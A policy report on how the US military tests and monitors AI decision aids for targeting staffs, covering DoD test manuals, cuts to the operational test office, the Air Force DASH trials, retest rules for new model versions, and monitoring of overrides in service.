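The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, which it defines as any software or equipment that operates wholly or partly using AI. The manual therefore appears to cover a stand-alone targeting aid that might fall outside Directive 3000.09.

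The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This is close to testing whether officers catch wrong recommendations. Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. The program manager must give testers access to the training data and state in advance what will trigger another operational test after fielding.

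The manual gives no sample sizes or pass marks. It defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a program could report workload without finding out whether the officers were overloaded. However, another clause calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. If the targeting aid has a vision model that labels buildings and a language model that summarises reports, the manual covers only the labels. A program manager can apply the manual's clauses on users to both, because an officer has to judge the summaries too. The text on the Pentagon's website still dates from December 2024, and the board that can waive non-statutory requirements could presumably waive this one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled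 Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, during development.

In August 2025, the Pentagon adopted the human readiness scale, which rates how ready a technology is for people to use safely and effectively. The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) explains that a program should raise its human readiness level along with its level on the older technical readiness scale. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, level 8 involves finished hardware and software and representative users, and level 9 means successful use in operations with "systematic monitoring of human system performance".

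The scale is useful in a schedule review, where a program at technical level 8 and human level 4 has an obvious problem. It can't replace a catch rate, because two systems could both reach level 8 while their users caught very different shares of wrong advice. A program should also treat the rating as lapsed whenever a new model arrives, until staffs have used it in a test.

### The operational test office after the 2025 cuts

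Someone independent has to check that a program was tested properly. For the larger American programs, this is the job of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 and which wrote Manual 5000.101. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and any functions the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and that the order left 30.

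*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. The testing office's staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

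Some posts have come back, and those listed in GAO's tables add up to 45 in January 2026. The recovery is uneven, with nine of ten posts in the cyber program but only five of nineteen in land warfare. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. In GAO's table, 173 is the number after the removals, though Breaking Defense describes it as the number before them.

Testing oversight is weakest for fast-track programs. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to monitor more of them, but only 15 of roughly 110 were on its list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast-track route to avoid some operational tests.

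The public can also see less. An official performing the duties of director signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. By 31 July, the office's website no longer had any of its unclassified annual reports, according to a letter of protest from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that a separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

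A program manager should ask early whether the system is on the oversight list, and plan as if it is not. The services' own test agencies run operational tests even for systems that are not on the list, and they can provide an independent tester to sign the thresholds. Without an outside reviewer, the office that wants to field the software would also judge whether it is ready.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

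The best-documented American trials of AI advice for battle staffs are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, software teams build tools alongside battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces in a fight. The officers then try the tools in a simulated battle.

In the first DASH sprint, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Later events added harder tasks, and a May 2026 event called MASH combined them.

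| Event | Task for the software | Results the Air Force reported |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible against a target or other object | Teams with software decided in a seventh of the time, and machine errors were "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options, accuracy on par with people |
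| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build whole courses of action | The best software took under a minute and 97% of its plans were viable; people took about 19 minutes and 48% of theirs were |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks | One officer's team did five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one |

The gains in speed are too large to dismiss, even though almost all the published numbers come from the Air Force's own press releases. The 48% figure is also a serious reason to doubt that unaided staff work is safe, because about half of the plans that people made by hand under those conditions would not have worked.

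The experiments show much less about judgment. In DASH 1, everyone worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The DASH 3 figures that Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compare the best software with typical human performance. A program manager needs to know how good the final plans were when people used the software, but no published figure shows this.

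AI tools can also produce more options than a person can check. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 options per problem, and a person with three minutes for each problem would have 0.6 seconds to look at each option. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to over 90%. Trials are meant to find such faults, but at 70% validity, somebody would have to notice the 90 invalid options in a list of 300.

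None of the published accounts mentions seeded errors or reports how often people caught bad advice. After DASH 3, the Air Force said its team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. If there were none, nobody learned whether the battle managers would have spotted one. They came to trust the tools more during the event, and one lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions". Such outputs can serve as drafts, provided the officer can tell which parts are wrong.

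MASH went further by asking the officers to evaluate the software. They looked for faults in its logic, and developers sitting behind them changed the code (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is a good way to improve a product, but it can't also serve as an operational test, because the software kept changing and the officers knew their job was to find faults. In July, the colonel in charge said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

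The latest sprint comes closer to testing discretion. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario and set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. They have published no outcome figures, but they could produce a useful one by counting how often crews changed their decisions when the rules changed but the software's advice did not. Adding ten seeded errors and varying the order of the runs would require little extra work, since the crews, scenarios and measuring software are already in place.

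### Which software changes need a retest

A test result describes only the version of the software that was tested. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models make the "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete because the models do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May 2026, so a unit may receive replacement software from several companies.

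People should take part in a retest if a change affects what they see, how the software goes wrong or how much time they have. Retesting everything after every change would be impossible, and most changes don't need it.

| Change | Test before general use |
|---|---|
| A security fix | An automatic check that the outputs on stored cases are identical |
| A new vision or language model | The model alone, then six staffs |
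| A new confidence threshold or ranking formula | The model alone, then one staff at the planned pace to check the workload |
| A new screen or a new style of explanation | Six staffs, with the old version and the new one |
| A new region, season, sensor or type of target | The model alone on local data, then six staffs with local cases |
| A faster pace or fewer reviewers | Staffs at the new pace, even though the software is the same |

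Testing the model alone is quick, but it can't replace testing with the staffs. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

The program keeps a short standing set of seeded cases for the six staffs. About half should stay the same each time so that testers can compare versions. The rest should come from mistakes the new model makes, with the explanations it gives for them, because a set built from the old model's faults might test for errors that no longer occur. The supplier must never see the set, and no staff should see the same case twice.

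A program that has to field a new model within 30 days could use them like this:

1. On days 1 to 5, testers run the new model alone on data that the supplier has never seen, and list its mistakes.
2. On days 6 to 10, they turn some of those mistakes into new seeded cases.
3. On days 11 to 20, six staffs each work one shift of 96 targets, including 10 seeded errors.
4. On days 21 to 25, the program manager compares the results with the last version and decides.
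5. On days 26 to 30, one unit starts using the new model, with the old one ready to take over.

This test checks for serious deterioration. If the new model led staffs to accept 20% of errors, they would accept about 12 of the 60, which would be obvious. A rise in the share of errors accepted from 2% to 5% would probably go unnoticed until later tests or live monitoring.

Manual 5000.101 calls for the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when problems appear, but a unit can return to an earlier version only if the supplier still provides it. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep each version available for perhaps six months after replacing it.

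### Monitoring a system in service

Between tests, the monthly logs can show that a unit has changed how it works. The two signs to look for are shorter reviews and an absence of overrides. But when a unit handles few recommendations, overrides can disappear by chance. A unit that normally overrides 8% of recommendations and handles 20 a week will have no overrides in nearly one week in five. At 100 recommendations a week, a week without overrides would almost never happen by chance.

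Analysts should compare review times for similar targets. If the typical review of a building near homes falls from nine minutes to four, the staff may have become more skilled, may be rushing to clear a backlog, or may have stopped checking. The logs can't show which, but the program office can find out by running part of the standing test set with that unit within a week. If the unit still catches the errors, the faster reviews are an improvement. If it doesn't, the commander should slow the release of targets until the office finds the cause.

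Checks of unaided skill need enough cases as well. Suppose an officer judged 80% of cases correctly without the software last year and 65% this year. With 40 cases in each test, the drop could easily be due to chance. If five officers together show the same drop with 200 cases in each test, the unit has almost certainly lost skill.

An incident report should be short enough to complete during a shift. It should include the software version, what the screen showed, what the officer did and how the problem was found. Officers should report near misses too. Each wrong recommendation that an officer catches in live work gives testers a realistic case they don't have to invent, and they should add it to the standing test set after someone removes the classified details.

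Reports also have to reach a person who can act on them. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, writes that in November 2026 the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the Maven program, and that the office above it, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all but two leadership posts from its website. Units may have internal contacts that the public can't see. The incident form should still name a contact and a deputy and give a telephone number, and someone should call that number every month.

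### Is testing worth the delay?

Supporters of faster fielding have a good argument, because a delay leaves troops with the old software, which also makes mistakes. In the DASH trials, the alternative to AI was slow and often produced plans that would not work. Hegseth said that the test office's redundant work made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly, and estimated that his changes would save $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials critical of the cuts said that a smaller office could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

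On the other side, Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model when nobody has established how it fails. They add that the June presidential memorandum made assurance a priority without assigning it to an office or directing money to it. Despite the push for speed, the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

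The choice between an old and a new software version depends on how often each is wrong and how many of its errors staffs catch. In an invented example, the old version gets 10% of its strike recommendations wrong and staffs catch 90% of those errors, so 10 wrong strikes get through per 1,000 recommendations. The new version gets only 6% wrong. If staffs still catch 90% of the errors, 6 wrong strikes get through. But if the new version's fluent explanations lead staffs to catch only 70%, 18 get through, which is 8 more than with the old version.

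If the chance of the bad outcome is below one in three, fielding the new version at once is the better bet for the month that a test would take. Many program managers would take that bet, and they might be right to. But the bet covers only that month. If nobody runs the test, the unit won't find out whether the bad outcome has happened, and if it has, the 18 wrong strikes will continue for as long as the model is in use.

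Much of the delay is also avoidable. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon, including involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short rounds and continuing to ask users for their views. The department fully agreed with seven and partly with five, but by August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the Office of Senator Warren. A program manager could remove the slowest part of a retest without waiting for the policy to change, by booking six staffs for one week every quarter before anyone knows which model will arrive.
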